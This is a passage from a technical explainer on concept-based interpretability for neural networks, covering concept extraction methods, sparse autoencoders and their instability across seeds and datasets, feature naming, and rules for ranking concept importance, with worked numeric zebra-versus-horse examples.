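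Now suppose that every patch shows stripes and grass together, with activations (2, 2, 2) and (4, 4, 4). A single concept, (1, 1, 1), reproduces both exactly. The network has not changed, but with these patches stripes and grass merge into one concept. Asking for two concepts does not reliably separate them, because (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) fit no better than (1, 1, 1) with any second direction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that no method that only reconstructs the activations can reliably separate two features that always occur together, unless it makes further assumptions.

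The merger also makes the explanation of the class misleading. If the zebra logit is the sum of the first two activations, it does not depend on grass. Yet its sensitivity to (1, 1, 1) is 2, the same as its sensitivity to (1, 1, 0). An analyst who names the concept "striped animal on grass" would wrongly conclude that grass contributes to the prediction.

Varying the proportions helps only partly. The patches (2, 2, 1), (1, 1, 2) and (3, 3, 3) all contain both features. The directions (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) reproduce them exactly, but the directions (2, 2, 1) and (1, 1, 2) do too, and both solutions are non-negative. In the four-patch example, the patches with only stripes or only grass ruled out this kind of alternative. An analyst who suspects a merged concept should therefore look for images that show each feature alone, because more images of the same mixture would not help.

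### Concepts with more than one direction

Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery (MCD) represents each concept by a subspace instead of a single direction. A subspace consists of all linear combinations of several directions. For the concept "wheel", one direction could then correspond to the wheel's size and another to the viewing angle.

MCD first groups activation vectors that lie close to the same low-dimensional subspace. It then applies principal component analysis (PCA) to each group to find the directions along which the group varies most. MCD keeps the part of the activation space that the concepts do not cover as a separate remainder, so an analyst can see how much the concepts leave unexplained. ACE has no such check on the segments it discards.

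Grobrügge and colleagues found MCD's concepts hard to understand. MCD takes its vectors from positions in the layer's grid, so the regions it highlights look like blocks and often ignore the outlines of objects. Their variant, HU-MCD, first divides the images with the Segment Anything Model, a segmentation network trained on outlines drawn by people. HU-MCD sets the number of clusters to the average number of segments per image, whereas earlier work used fixed numbers such as 10 or 25. Instead of padding and enlarging the segments, it passes a mask through the network's layers along with the image, which removes activations that depend only on the hidden area.

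A study with 41 participants compared the three methods. Each participant saw an image with one highlighted region and had to match it to one of five concepts from the same class, each illustrated with example pictures.

| Method | Correct matches | Concepts rated recognisable | Recognisable and distinct |
|---|---|---|---|
| HU-MCD | 70% | 67% | 61% |
| ACE | 43% | 46% | 38% |
| MCD | 31% | 50% | 38% |

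Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The last column counts only concepts that the participant described differently from the others on the same screen. MCD's score drops the most in that column because many of its concepts for a class resembled one another.

Each participant judged five images per method, so each figure in the second column comes from 205 answers. The difference between HU-MCD and the other methods is too large to be due to chance. But the study measured whether people can recognise the groups, and HU-MCD starts from segments that resemble the regions people would outline. These segments make the concepts easier to recognise but limit the search to features with a shape people would draw. The search may miss a texture spread over several objects, or the contrast along an edge, even if the network relies on it.

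### What images of one class leave out

Extracting concepts from zebra photographs finds what the photographs have in common. This may include sky and grassland, which are also common in photographs of giraffes. A frequent concept may therefore not distinguish the class, so the methods need a separate importance score to judge whether it does.

Some distinguishing features cannot appear in the list. For example, a plain brown coat might lower the zebra logit and so help the network tell horses from zebras. Zebra photographs hardly ever show a plain brown coat, so a method that extracts concepts from them has no examples from which to form this one, even though adding a brown coat to a zebra would then change the prediction.

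Features that appear together throughout the class are harder to separate. Cutting up the images separates stripes from hooves, because they occupy different parts of the picture, but not "striped" from "black and white", since every striped patch of a zebra is also black and white. Adding pictures of pandas, which are black and white without stripes, and tigers, which have stripes in other colours, can help the method form two separate concepts.

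Examining a single class can still uncover unexpected regularities. For the ImageNet class "tailed frog", Grobrügge and colleagues found a concept consisting of human hands, presumably because people hold the frogs for the photograph. The network may therefore use hands to recognise the frog.

### The size of a piece and its surroundings

ACE cuts images into segments and enlarges each one to the network's full input size, so small and large objects can become identical. Suppose a picture of a metal part shows a defective hole 4 pixels wide in a 20-pixel segment, and an intended hole 40 pixels wide in a 200-pixel segment. When enlarged to 224 pixels, both segments show a hole about 45 pixels wide. A network that inspects parts from a fixed camera position may depend on this difference in size.

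Posada-Moreno and colleagues developed SPACE for industrial quality control, where such differences matter. SPACE cuts each image into a grid of equal squares and keeps those that matter most for the class according to a saliency map. It then fills an image of the required size with copies of each kept square, instead of enlarging the square. It reduces the activations with PCA, clusters them with an algorithm that does not assume round clusters, and scores the clusters with TCAV. The random comparison images come from other classes and also consist of tiled squares, so the two sets do not differ merely in being tiled.

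The square grid also solves a problem with ACE's segments. These follow changes in brightness and colour, so a scratch or a bend often lies on the border between two segments, and neither segment shows it with its surroundings. Posada-Moreno and colleagues report better results than ACE's on three quality-control datasets.

Tiling copies of a square creates artificial seams and repeating patterns, and a network that responds to textures may react to the repetition. A feature larger than one square never appears whole. An analyst can repeat the extraction with several square sizes to see which concepts still appear. Because SPACE keeps only the squares with high saliency, it also can't find a concept that the saliency map missed.

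Methods that read activations directly from the layer's grid, such as ICE and MCD, avoid these problems because the network processes the whole photograph. However, the activation at one position also depends on the surrounding area. The activation at a position on the grass next to a zebra may contain information about stripes, which brings back some of the mixing that cutting was supposed to remove.

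### One dictionary for all classes

The second approach trains a single dictionary on activations from all kinds of inputs and only then asks which of its directions matter for a class. Most current work uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rebuilds each activation vector h from a few directions. It has an encoder, which computes how much of each direction is present, and a decoder, which adds the directions up:

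z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The columns of W_dec are the concept directions, and z holds their amounts. In the basic version, σ replaces negative values with zero. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + α Σ z_i

The squared error makes the directions together retain the information in the activations. Without the second term, the SAE could use thousands of directions for every input, and no single direction would need to be meaningful on its own. The second term penalizes every amount above zero, so most amounts end up at exactly zero. Training also keeps the directions at length 1, because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the amounts smaller.

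The constant α sets the balance between accurate reconstruction and sparsity. If an input contains an amount m of a single direction, the loss is (m − z)² + αz, which is smallest at z = m − α/2, or at z = 0 if that value is negative. With α = 1, the SAE gives a strong concept of amount 5 a value of 4.5 and a faint concept of amount 0.4 a value of 0. A popular variant, TopK, has no sparsity penalty and keeps only the k largest amounts for each input. This avoids the shrinkage, but the analyst has to decide in advance how many concepts an input may contain.

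Penalizing the total amount makes merged concepts more likely. For the patch (2, 2, 2), separate directions for stripes and grass need amounts of 2.83 and 2, a total of 4.83. A single direction along (1, 1, 1) needs an amount of 3.46. Both solutions rebuild the patch perfectly, but the merged one has a 28% lower penalty. If the dictionary has room for a third direction, this lower penalty favours adding one for "stripes on grass", even when other images show stripes and grass separately.

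SAEs can handle far more data than the older methods. Fel and colleagues trained theirs on all 1.28 million ImageNet images. For DINOv2, a large vision network, this meant over 250 million activation vectors per pass through the data. The concepts they found included the shadows of dogs, the edges of petals, and barbers but not their customers.

Labels still have an advantage, however, when the concept is known in advance. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) studied how language models recognise whether a question is answerable and found that probes trained on the layer's activations outperformed SAE features.

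### How the training data shape the dictionary

A dictionary has a limited number of directions, and training allocates them according to how much each one lowers the loss. If there is room for one more, a concept present in amount 10 in one of every 10,000 inputs can lower the average squared error by at most 0.01, while a concept present in amount 1 in every tenth input can lower it by 0.1. Training therefore uses the direction for the fainter, more common concept, even if the rare one determines the class whenever it appears.

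Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, demonstrated the effect in a small language model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. They trained two SAEs on the same layer, each with 32,768 directions, using 400 million tokens (words or parts of words) for each. They used general text, mostly from the web, for one SAE and conversations with chatbots for the other. The table shows the share of the variation in the activations that each SAE reproduced.

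| Trained on | Tested on conversations | Tested on general text |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 81.2% | 74.2% |
| General text | 75.4% | 80.8% |

The gap of six percentage points hides a much larger gap for individual concepts. Kissane and colleagues examined how each SAE represented the model's "refusal direction", the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless requests. This is the same calculation as a difference-of-means CAV. The SAE trained on general text needed more than 32 directions to reproduce the refusal direction as well as a single direction from the other SAE did. They suggest that because harmful requests are rare in general text, the SAE would have gained too little from having a direction for them.

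They trained only one SAE per dataset, so part of the difference could be due to chance in training. They also trained SAEs on the base version of the model, before its training as a chatbot, and the results make it less likely that chance explains the whole difference. The base-model SAE trained on conversations reproduced the chat model's refusal direction better than the chat-model SAE trained on general text, so in this case the data mattered more than the version of the model.

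A dictionary trained on everyday photographs may have few directions for the lesions that matter to a classifier of retinal images, even if it reconstructs those images fairly well on average. The analyst can train a dictionary on images from the relevant field, or add more of them to the general training set. Either choice gives the dictionary more directions for that field, so the number of concepts on a topic depends as much on the dictionary's training data as on the network.

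The concepts found also depend on how the activations are sampled. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared random sampling with a method that picks activations as different from one another as possible. In the language model Gemma-2-2B, the vectors in the smallest diverse sample were on average 29% longer than those in the full data. Dictionaries trained on diverse samples reconstructed activations less accurately, but in 79% of comparisons a language model could describe their features more accurately. A set of concepts that is easy to describe may therefore be less representative of what the network usually computes.

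### Different dictionaries from the same data

SAEs start from random weights, which affect the features they learn. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random seed. They then paired the features of the two SAEs to maximize average similarity. A feature counted as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

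By this standard, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their features. For Llama 3 8B, a larger model, with dictionaries of 131,000 features, the overlap was 30%. Across nine dictionaries trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of the features in a dictionary had no match in any of the other eight. Overlap fell with larger dictionaries and more active features per input, and rose with longer training. The basic SAE, which penalizes the size of feature activations, was more stable than TopK.

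Many of the unmatched features made sense. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a description of it predicted its activations well. A single run can therefore miss features that another run finds, so a concept's absence from one dictionary is weak evidence that the network lacks it.

Image networks have the same problem, and it affects the explanations of classes. In one example from Fel and colleagues, the second most important concept for "rabbit" in one run had no close counterpart in another, where the best match had a cosine similarity of 0.58. They measured stability by finding the best pairing of concepts between runs and averaging the cosine similarity of the pairs, using four runs on DINOv2 that differed only in the random seed. They saw a similar pattern when they changed 5% or 10% of the data.

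| Method | Variation reproduced | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Convex matrix factorisation | 55.5% | 0.933 |
| Semi-non-negative matrix factorisation | 67.4% | 0.925 |
| Basic SAE | 83.9% | 0.710 |
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.542 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.927 |

The archetypal SAE in the last row is their remedy. It requires every direction to be a weighted average of real activation vectors, with weights that are non-negative and add up to 1. Using all the vectors would take too much computation, so they summarise the data by 32,000 cluster centres C and learn the weights W. The relaxed version adds a small correction Λ of limited size:

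D = WC + Λ

This dictionary D combines the stability of the older factorisations with the accuracy of an SAE, but part of the stability may come from its starting point. The published pseudocode starts each direction at one of the cluster centres and the correction at zero, without adding any randomness. Runs that use the same centres therefore start from the same dictionary.

Stable directions can still be wrong, so Fel and colleagues ran two tests of whether the directions were meaningful. In one, they made collages of four objects from a known set and checked whether a single direction could indicate if a given object was present. On DINOv2, the relaxed archetypal SAE was right 94% of the time and TopK 81%. Each set had 9 to 20 objects, so always answering "absent" would be right 56% to 80% of the time, which makes TopK's result look weak.

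The other test measured how closely the dictionary's directions matched the weight vectors the classifier uses to compute its logits. For a ResNet and dictionaries of about 32,000 directions, the average similarity between a weight vector and its closest direction was 0.62 for the relaxed archetypal SAE and 0.31 for TopK. This shows that the dictionary contains directions that affect the classes. But a high similarity is not always useful for an explanation, because a direction identical to the zebra weights would explain "zebra" by "zebra".

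### What seed dependence means

A feature that does not reappear in other training runs could be noise or one of several equally good ways to describe something real. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 to find out. For each feature, they calculated the share of other runs that had a feature whose decoder direction matched its own with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. This share averaged about 75%. Roughly half the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%.

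These figures are more encouraging than those of Paulo and Belrose, but the two studies used different models and dictionary sizes, and Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder vectors to match. More training did not remove the unstable features, whose share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

The unstable features nevertheless lay in much the same region of activation space in every run. For example, in a four-dimensional region, one run might find the directions (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and so on, and another might find (½, ½, ½, ½), (½, ½, −½, −½) and two similar ones. Every cosine between the two sets is 0.5 or −0.5, so no feature counts as reappearing under the 0.7 rule, although both sets cover the same region. Gerasimov and colleagues created artificial data with 20 true features in a two-dimensional plane and 80 others in general positions. The SAEs found the 80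 in nearly every run, but each feature in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs.

This supports describing some concepts by a subspace, as MCD does, though Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable feature arises this way. Removing the unstable features harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions far less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable features mostly responded to punctuation, capital letters and fragments of words.

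The amount of training data also affects reproducibility. Ghosh and colleagues compared dictionaries trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activation vectors with a reference trained on 500 million. With one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the share of features that matched the reference rose from 2.2% to 16.9% and then 28.9%. Reconstruction quality was already close to the reference at 25 million, so good reconstruction doesn't show that the features would stay the same with more data.

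In two of the three matched pairs shown as examples, the feature has the same position in both dictionaries. This would be unlikely if the runs had started from unrelated weights, so the percentages might be lower with different seeds. The comparison also has no natural upper limit against which to judge the percentages. If two dictionaries trained on all 500 million vectors shared only 30% to 40% of their features, 28.9% would be close to the best possible result.

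Ghosh and colleagues prove that a dictionary trained on a random part of the data approaches the one trained on all of it as the amount of data grows, provided that training finds the best solution and only one best set of directions exists. With the patches (2, 2, 1), (1, 1, 2) and (3, 3, 3), several solutions are equally good, and no amount of similar data would make one better than the others. A unique best solution can also be wrong, since an SAE trained on images where stripes and grass always appear together may return one merged direction for both in every run.

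Training several dictionaries with different seeds shows which features are unstable, so an analyst listing the concepts extracted for a class can report how often each one reappears. As with repeated TCAV runs, changing the seed does not reveal errors that come from the data. Gerasimov and colleagues built new dictionaries from the features that recurred most often across runs. After brief further training, these dictionaries reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE.

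### Naming what the method has found

An extracted direction has no name. Researchers usually name it by running the network on a collection of inputs, picking the ones that activate the direction most, and asking a person or a language model what those inputs have in common. The name therefore depends on the collection, as the labels from Network Dissection did.

A unit's activation might be 3 times the amount of stripes plus 2 times the amount of grass, with each amount between 0 and 1. In wildlife photographs, zebras on grassland activate the unit most, at 5. In a clothing catalogue, striped shirts activate it most, at 3. In pictures of football pitches, plain grass activates it most, at 2. Three analysts, each using a different one of these image sets, could label the same unit "zebra", "striped fabric" and "lawn", and each would have convincing examples.

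In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) found that individual units in BERT's final layer seemed to represent a simple concept when they looked at the most activating sentences from one dataset, but the pattern was different with sentences from another. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) describes the concepts from different datasets as entirely unrelated. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest distinguishing directions that represent a concept within one dataset from those that do so everywhere, and recommend using several datasets.

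Using inputs from varied sources reduces the risk. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studied units that promote one particular next word and drew the most activating texts from a large corpus made up of many smaller collections. Each unit's texts came from at least two of these, which makes a shared pattern more convincing. According to the paper, the illusion could still arise if a unit reached its highest activations in only one kind of text, because the top examples would then all be of that kind and the unit's other responses would stay hidden.

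Even a good collection of examples reveals little about a unit if the analyst looks only at those that activate it most strongly. A unit that is active on 2% of a million images responds to 20,000 of them, and the 20 strongest examples make up 0.1% of those. Examples from the middle of the activation range show whether the unit's name also fits its ordinary behaviour. Examples chosen for their effect on the class, which the next section covers, may suggest another name.

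Researchers can test a name by giving it to a language model and asking it to predict which new inputs activate the feature. Paulo and Belrose did this with 100 active and 100 inactive texts per feature, and the average score was 0.72 out of 1. The test detects vague or wrong names, but it has the same weakness as the search if the new inputs come from the same source. In the example above, "striped fabric" would score very well on more pictures from the clothing catalogue.

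A high score also does not show that the network learned the concept. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, many features still received names that predicted their activations well. This is plausible because even an untrained network passes on information about its input words, so a direction can respond to a particular word without any learning. But the random network's features rarely reappeared with a new seed, while many of the trained network's features did. A name is therefore more trustworthy if the feature recurs across runs and the name still predicts its activations on data from a new source.

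## Ranking extracted concepts for a class

Extracted concepts need a separate score for their importance to a class, because a direction that helps reproduce the activations may hardly affect the class's logit. Researchers use several scoring rules, which can rank different concepts highest.

### Zebra, with horse as the rival

Suppose a dictionary has three concepts and each logit is a weighted sum of their amounts. The first row of the table gives the average amount of each concept in zebra photographs.

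| | Grass | Horse shape | Stripes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean amount | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Weight on the zebra logit | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Weight on the horse logit | 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.5 |
| Contribution to the zebra logit | 0.5 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| Contribution to the horse logit | 0.5 | 3.2 | −1.0 |
| Contribution to the margin of zebra over horse | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |

The top-ranked concept for the zebra class depends on the measure used. Grass ranks first by amount, stripes rank first by weight (the sensitivity of the zebra logit to the concept), and horse shape ranks first by contribution (weight times amount). Stripes account for the entire margin between the zebra and horse logits, 5.7 − 2.7 = 3.0, because grass and horse shape raise both logits equally.

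All of these rankings describe the same network correctly. An analyst who wants to know why the classifier scores zebra above horse needs the last row, but that ranking changes when zebra is compared with a different class. For example, if the weights on the tiger logit are 0.1, −0.6 and 0.9, horse shape contributes 4 × (0.8 + 0.6) = 5.6 to the margin of zebra over tiger, and stripes contribute only 0.2.

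### Gradients, amounts and baselines

Let u_i be the amount of concept i in an image and v_i its direction, so that the activations are approximately Σ u_i v_i. In *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) fed this sum into the rest of the network and treated the logit as a function of the concept amounts. Any method for scoring pixels can then be used to score concepts, and they adapted seven such methods.

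The simplest score is the gradient, ∂g/∂u_i. It equals the sensitivity that TCAV computes for the direction v_i, and ACE ranks its clusters by the share of images on which this sensitivity is positive. The size of the gradient depends on the length of v_i, which is arbitrary. If an extraction method makes the stripe direction twice as long, the average amount of stripes falls from 2 to 1 and the gradient rises from 1.0 to 2.0. Multiplying the gradient by the amount fixes this, since the product is 2.0 in both cases.

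Gradient times activation, as this product is called, still uses the gradient at a single point. Integrated gradients instead averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline u′ to the actual amounts u:

φ_i = (u_i − u′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂g/∂u_i (u′ + α(u − u′)) dα

The scores then add up to the difference between the logit at the input and the logit at the baseline. Fel and colleagues approximate the integral with 30 points and use a baseline of zero for every concept.

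Two other rules change one amount at a time. Occlusion sets a concept's amount to zero and records how far the logit falls, while insertion starts with every concept at zero and adds one. The table compares the rules on two small nonlinear models. In the first, the zebra logit rises with the amount of stripes up to 1 and then stays flat. In the second, the logit is the product of the amounts of stripes and horse shape, so neither has an effect without the other. The amounts are again 2 for stripes and 4 for horse shape.

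| Rule | Logit = min(stripes, 1): stripes | Logit = stripes × shape: stripes, shape |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 4, 2 |
| Gradient times activation | 0 | 8, 8 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 4, 4 |
| Occlusion | 1 | 8, 8 |
| Insertion | 1 | 0, 0 |
| Actual logit | 1 | 8 |

In the second model, occlusion gives each concept credit for the whole logit of 8, because removing either concept reduces the logit to zero. Insertion gives neither concept any credit. Only integrated gradients divides the logit between the two concepts.

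The ranking also depends on the baseline. No photograph has zero of every concept, so a baseline of zero compares a zebra photograph with an input that the network never receives. An analyst could use the average horse photograph instead. If its amounts are 5 for grass, 4 for horse shape and 0 for stripes, integrated gradients in the linear example gives grass and horse shape scores of 0 and stripes a score of 2.0. Horse shape drops from first place to a tie for last, although the class examples and the network are the same.

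### Sobol indices

CRAFT ranks its concepts by Sobol indices, which measure how much of the variation in the logit involves each concept. As Fel and colleagues describe the method, it multiplies every amount by its own random number between 0 and 1 and computes the logit, many times over. The index of concept i is

S_i = E[variance of the logit when only multiplier i varies] / total variance of the logit

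where the expectation is over the values of the other multipliers. In a linear model, the index is the square of the concept's contribution divided by the sum of all the squares. For the zebra logit, this gives 1.7% for grass, 70.7% for horse shape and 27.6% for stripes. Squaring makes the leading concept look more dominant than it does in the contributions, where horse shape has 56% of the total.

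Squaring also removes the sign. Stripes have an index of 8.7% for the horse logit, but the list doesn't show that they count against "horse".

The Sobol index takes interactions between concepts into account, unlike a gradient at one point. If the logit is stripes times shape, each concept has an index of 4/7, or 57%. The two indices add up to more than 100% because the variation that depends on both concepts counts towards each of them.

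### When the rules agree

If the logits are a linear function of the chosen layer, changing the amount of a concept has the same effect at every input, namely the dot product of v_i and the weight vector w of the class. Gradient times activation, integrated gradients and occlusion with a zero baseline all reduce to

φ_i = u_i (v_i · w)

An appendix by Fel and colleagues gives half this value for integrated gradients. That looks like a slip, but a constant factor would not change the ranking. The appendix also covers RISE, which averages the logit over random multipliers while keeping concept i at its full amount. In the zebra example, with no constant term in the logit, RISE gives 3.1 for grass, 4.45 for horse shape and 3.85 for stripes. These values differ from the contributions but rank the concepts in the same order.

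Some rules give different results. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over slightly altered inputs, both reduce to the weight alone, so they rank stripes first. VarGrad measures how much the gradient varies. Because the gradient is constant, every concept gets a score of zero.

Fel and colleagues prove that the four agreeing rules are optimal in this layer under three tests that remove or restore concepts. This is not very surprising, because removing a concept from a linear layer changes the output by that concept's contribution. The agreement also doesn't settle which concepts are relevant, since all four rules explain a single logit relative to an input without concepts. In the example, all four rank horse shape first, even though it doesn't help distinguish a zebra from a horse.

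The order also depends on how finely the dictionary divides the features. Suppose another extraction run finds "horse legs" and "horse body" instead of one horse shape, and each contributes 1.6. Stripes then rank first with 2.0, even though the network and the scoring rule are the same. Before comparing rankings from different dictionaries, an analyst should add up the contributions of concepts that belong together.

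### The part of the logit without a concept

These scores explain the logit that the network computes from the reconstructed activations. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) separates two possible errors. The contributions may not add up to the reconstructed logit, and the reconstructed logit may differ from the original one.

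They prove that if the logit is a linear function of the amounts plus a constant, the first error is zero for insertion, occlusion and gradient times activation. This result applies to raw logits. Converting them into probabilities makes the function nonlinear, and the rules can then disagree.

The second error depends on the quality of the dictionary. For a linear final layer, the typical error in the logit is at most the length of the class's weight vector times the typical reconstruction error. Kůr and colleagues checked this on a ResNet-50 with five extraction methods and 5, 25 or 50 concepts. Before the final layer, the actual error was about a quarter of this limit, because the reconstruction errors lay mostly in directions that hardly affect the logits.

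For nonlinear functions, a limit on the first error can be derived from how fast the gradient changes. This limit is correct but of little practical use, because the resulting limit on the total error was hundreds of times too large or more. It is easier to measure the gap between the logits of an image and its reconstruction directly. If a zebra photograph has a logit of 7.0 and its reconstruction has 5.7, no concept on the list accounts for the remaining 1.3, and the analyst can report this number with the ranking.

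### Completeness and Shapley values

A list of concepts may also be too short to explain the classifier's decisions. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, measure this with a completeness score. They reduce each image to its similarity to each concept at each position, and set low similarities to zero. A small network then learns to turn these numbers back into activations, and the rest of the original classifier uses the result to predict the class. The score is

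η = (accuracy from the concepts − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the classifier − accuracy of guessing)

Suppose a classifier of 50 kinds of animal is right 90% of the time, random guessing is right 2% of the time, and predictions from the concepts alone are right 46% of the time. The completeness is then (46 − 2)/(90 − 2) = 0.5.

To divide this score among the concepts, Yeh and colleagues use Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing the proceeds of joint work. Their ConceptSHAP score for concept i is

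s_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] · [ η(S ∪ {i}) − η(S) ]

where m is the number of concepts and S runs over all sets of concepts without i. The score is the average increase in completeness when one adds concept i, over all possible orders of adding the concepts. Suppose stripes alone have a completeness of 0.6, horse shape alone has 0.5, and both together have 0.9. Stripes add 0.6 if they come first and 0.4 if they come second, so their score is 0.5. Horse shape gets 0.4, and the two scores add up to 0.9. This is the only rule that divides the total completely, treats interchangeable concepts equally, gives nothing to a concept that never adds anything, and is additive when one combines several completeness scores.

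Shapley values can detect concepts that matter only in combination. Suppose an image belongs to a class if it contains exactly one of two features. Knowing whether one feature is present doesn't help predict the class, but knowing about both predicts it perfectly, so each concept gets a Shapley value of 0.5. Gradient-based scores can miss such concepts. If the logit is a + b − 2ab, where a and b are 1 when their feature is present and 0 otherwise, its derivative with respect to a is 1 − 2b. This is positive for class examples that contain only the first feature and negative for those that contain only the second. With equal numbers of both, the first concept's TCAV score is 0.5, which suggests that it has no effect.

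Calculating the scores exactly requires the completeness of every set of concepts. There are about 9 × 10¹⁵ sets for 53 concepts, so an analyst has to estimate the scores from a sample of sets.

Yeh and colleagues tried the method on 50 kinds of animals and found 53 concepts after removing duplicates. To rank concepts within one class, they compute completeness only on images of that class. A concept that showed grass was important for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats. In a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, four concepts reached a completeness of 0.97. In theory, their scores should add up to the same value, but the reported scores add up to only 0.90.

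The film reviews also show that two measures of relevance can rank concepts differently. One concept covered direct criticism, with words such as "worst" and "awful", and another covered milder negative remarks. Adding phrases typical of the first to every test review lowered the average predicted score from 0.516 to 0.103, while adding phrases typical of the second lowered it only to 0.364. Yet the milder concept had the higher ConceptSHAP score, 0.306 compared with 0.280. Yeh and colleagues suspect that the milder concept helps to identify weakly negative reviews that the other does not explain.

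Completeness measures how well the concepts predict the correct class, which can differ from how much the classifier uses them. Suppose a layer encodes grassland but the zebra logit does not depend on it. If most zebra photographs show grassland, the small network can learn to turn "grassland" into activations that the classifier labels as zebra, and grassland gets a positive score. Kůr and colleagues note that the score compares predictions with the true labels, so a set of concepts could reach full completeness even if the predictions made from it contain different mistakes from the classifier's. Their own measure compares the predictions with the classifier's outputs instead, but it also allows a new function to be learned from the concepts, so it has the same problem with features that the classifier encodes but does not use.

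### Tracing relevance backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is an older method that explains a single prediction by dividing its logit among the units of each layer, from the output back to the pixels. If unit i adds z_ij to the total input z_j of unit j in the next layer, it receives the share

R_(i←j) = (z_ij / z_j) · R_j

of unit j's relevance. Suppose unit j has a relevance of 2 and receives 3 from a unit for stripes and 1 from a unit for grass. The stripe unit gets 1.5 and the grass unit 0.5. Because no relevance is lost, the values in every layer add up to the original logit. The shares become very large when positive and negative inputs almost cancel, so practical versions of LRP modify this formula, and different modifications give different scores.

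*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) introduced concept relevance propagation, which traces only the relevance that passes through chosen units. The method treats each unit of a convolutional layer as a concept, so it needs no separate dictionary. To see the role of "fur" in the prediction "dog", an analyst sets the relevance of all other units in that layer to zero and propagates the remaining relevance back to the pixels. This produces a heatmap for fur alone, whose values sum to fur's contribution.

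An ordinary heatmap can give the wrong impression of how much a concept contributes. In an example from Achtibat and colleagues, a dog's eye is bright in the heatmap, although the fur has more total relevance. The eye's relevance is concentrated in a few pixels, while the fur's is spread over most of the animal. In a photograph of a northern flicker, a woodpecker, the ordinary heatmap showed the most relevance on the head. Concept relevance propagation attributed more relevance to the dotted pattern on the body than to any other concept.

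The method also changes how an analyst interprets a unit. The previous section described naming a feature from the inputs that activate it most. Achtibat and colleagues instead select the inputs on which the unit is most relevant to a class. In a network trained on ImageNet, they examined several units that responded to a watermark on a photograph of a safe. The images that activated these units most suggested "white strokes", while the images chosen by relevance showed written characters.

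One unit had high relevance for many classes with similar watermarks, including "whistle", "mop" and "can opener". For pumas and spiderwebs, however, the network used it to recognise whiskers and the threads of the web. Giving the unit a single name would hide that it detects an accidental feature in some classes and a real one in others.

Choosing images by relevance instead of activation makes little difference in the layer just before the logits. With the basic formula, a unit's relevance there is its activation times a fixed weight, so if the weight is positive, both methods select the same images. In earlier layers, a unit's effect depends on the rest of the image, so the two methods can select different images.

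Four units that all responded to buttons are a real counterpart to the zebra example. On pictures of remote controls, two units for round buttons had positive relevance for the correct class, and a unit for keyboard layouts had negative relevance. On pictures of laptops, the signs were roughly reversed. The fourth unit contributed little to either class but was highly relevant for typewriter keyboards. An analyst who looked only at the activations might have merged all four into one "buttons" concept.

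### Classes with more than one strategy

Ranking after extraction can only reorder the directions that the extraction method has found. Suppose that across zebra photographs, the amount of grass has a standard deviation of 3 and the amount of stripes has a standard deviation of 1. PCA would choose grass as its first direction because grass varies more. But if the zebra logit has a weight of 0.1 on grass and 1.0 on stripes, a change of one standard deviation changes the logit by 0.3 for grass and by 1 for stripes. Fel and colleagues describe the opposite problem, in which PCA misses a dog's head because it appears in every photograph of the class and so varies little.

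*Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues, 2022) introduces two methods that use relevance during the extraction itself. The first, principal relevant component analysis, looks for the subspace of a layer that carries the most relevance for a prediction, rather than the most variation. The second, disentangled relevant subspace analysis, looks for several subspaces that capture different patterns. Both leave out features that the prediction does not depend on. The directions they find are specific to what is being explained, so those found for "zebra" may be unsuitable for "horse".

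One class can involve several such patterns because a network may recognise different images of it by different features. Fel and colleagues study this by computing the concepts' contributions for each image separately and finding the concept that contributes most. They define a concept's prevalence as the share of images in which it contributes most, and its reliability as the classifier's accuracy on those images.

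For the class "lemon" in a ResNet-50, the texture of the peel ranked first in about 90% of the images. A pile of round yellow objects ranked first in a smaller group, and the network classified only 40% of those images correctly. This low accuracy does not prove that the concept misled the network, because photographs of piled fruit may be harder to classify for other reasons. The contributions also suggested that the network mistook an orange for a lemon because of its peel, and a cathedral roof for a lemon because of its wedge shape.

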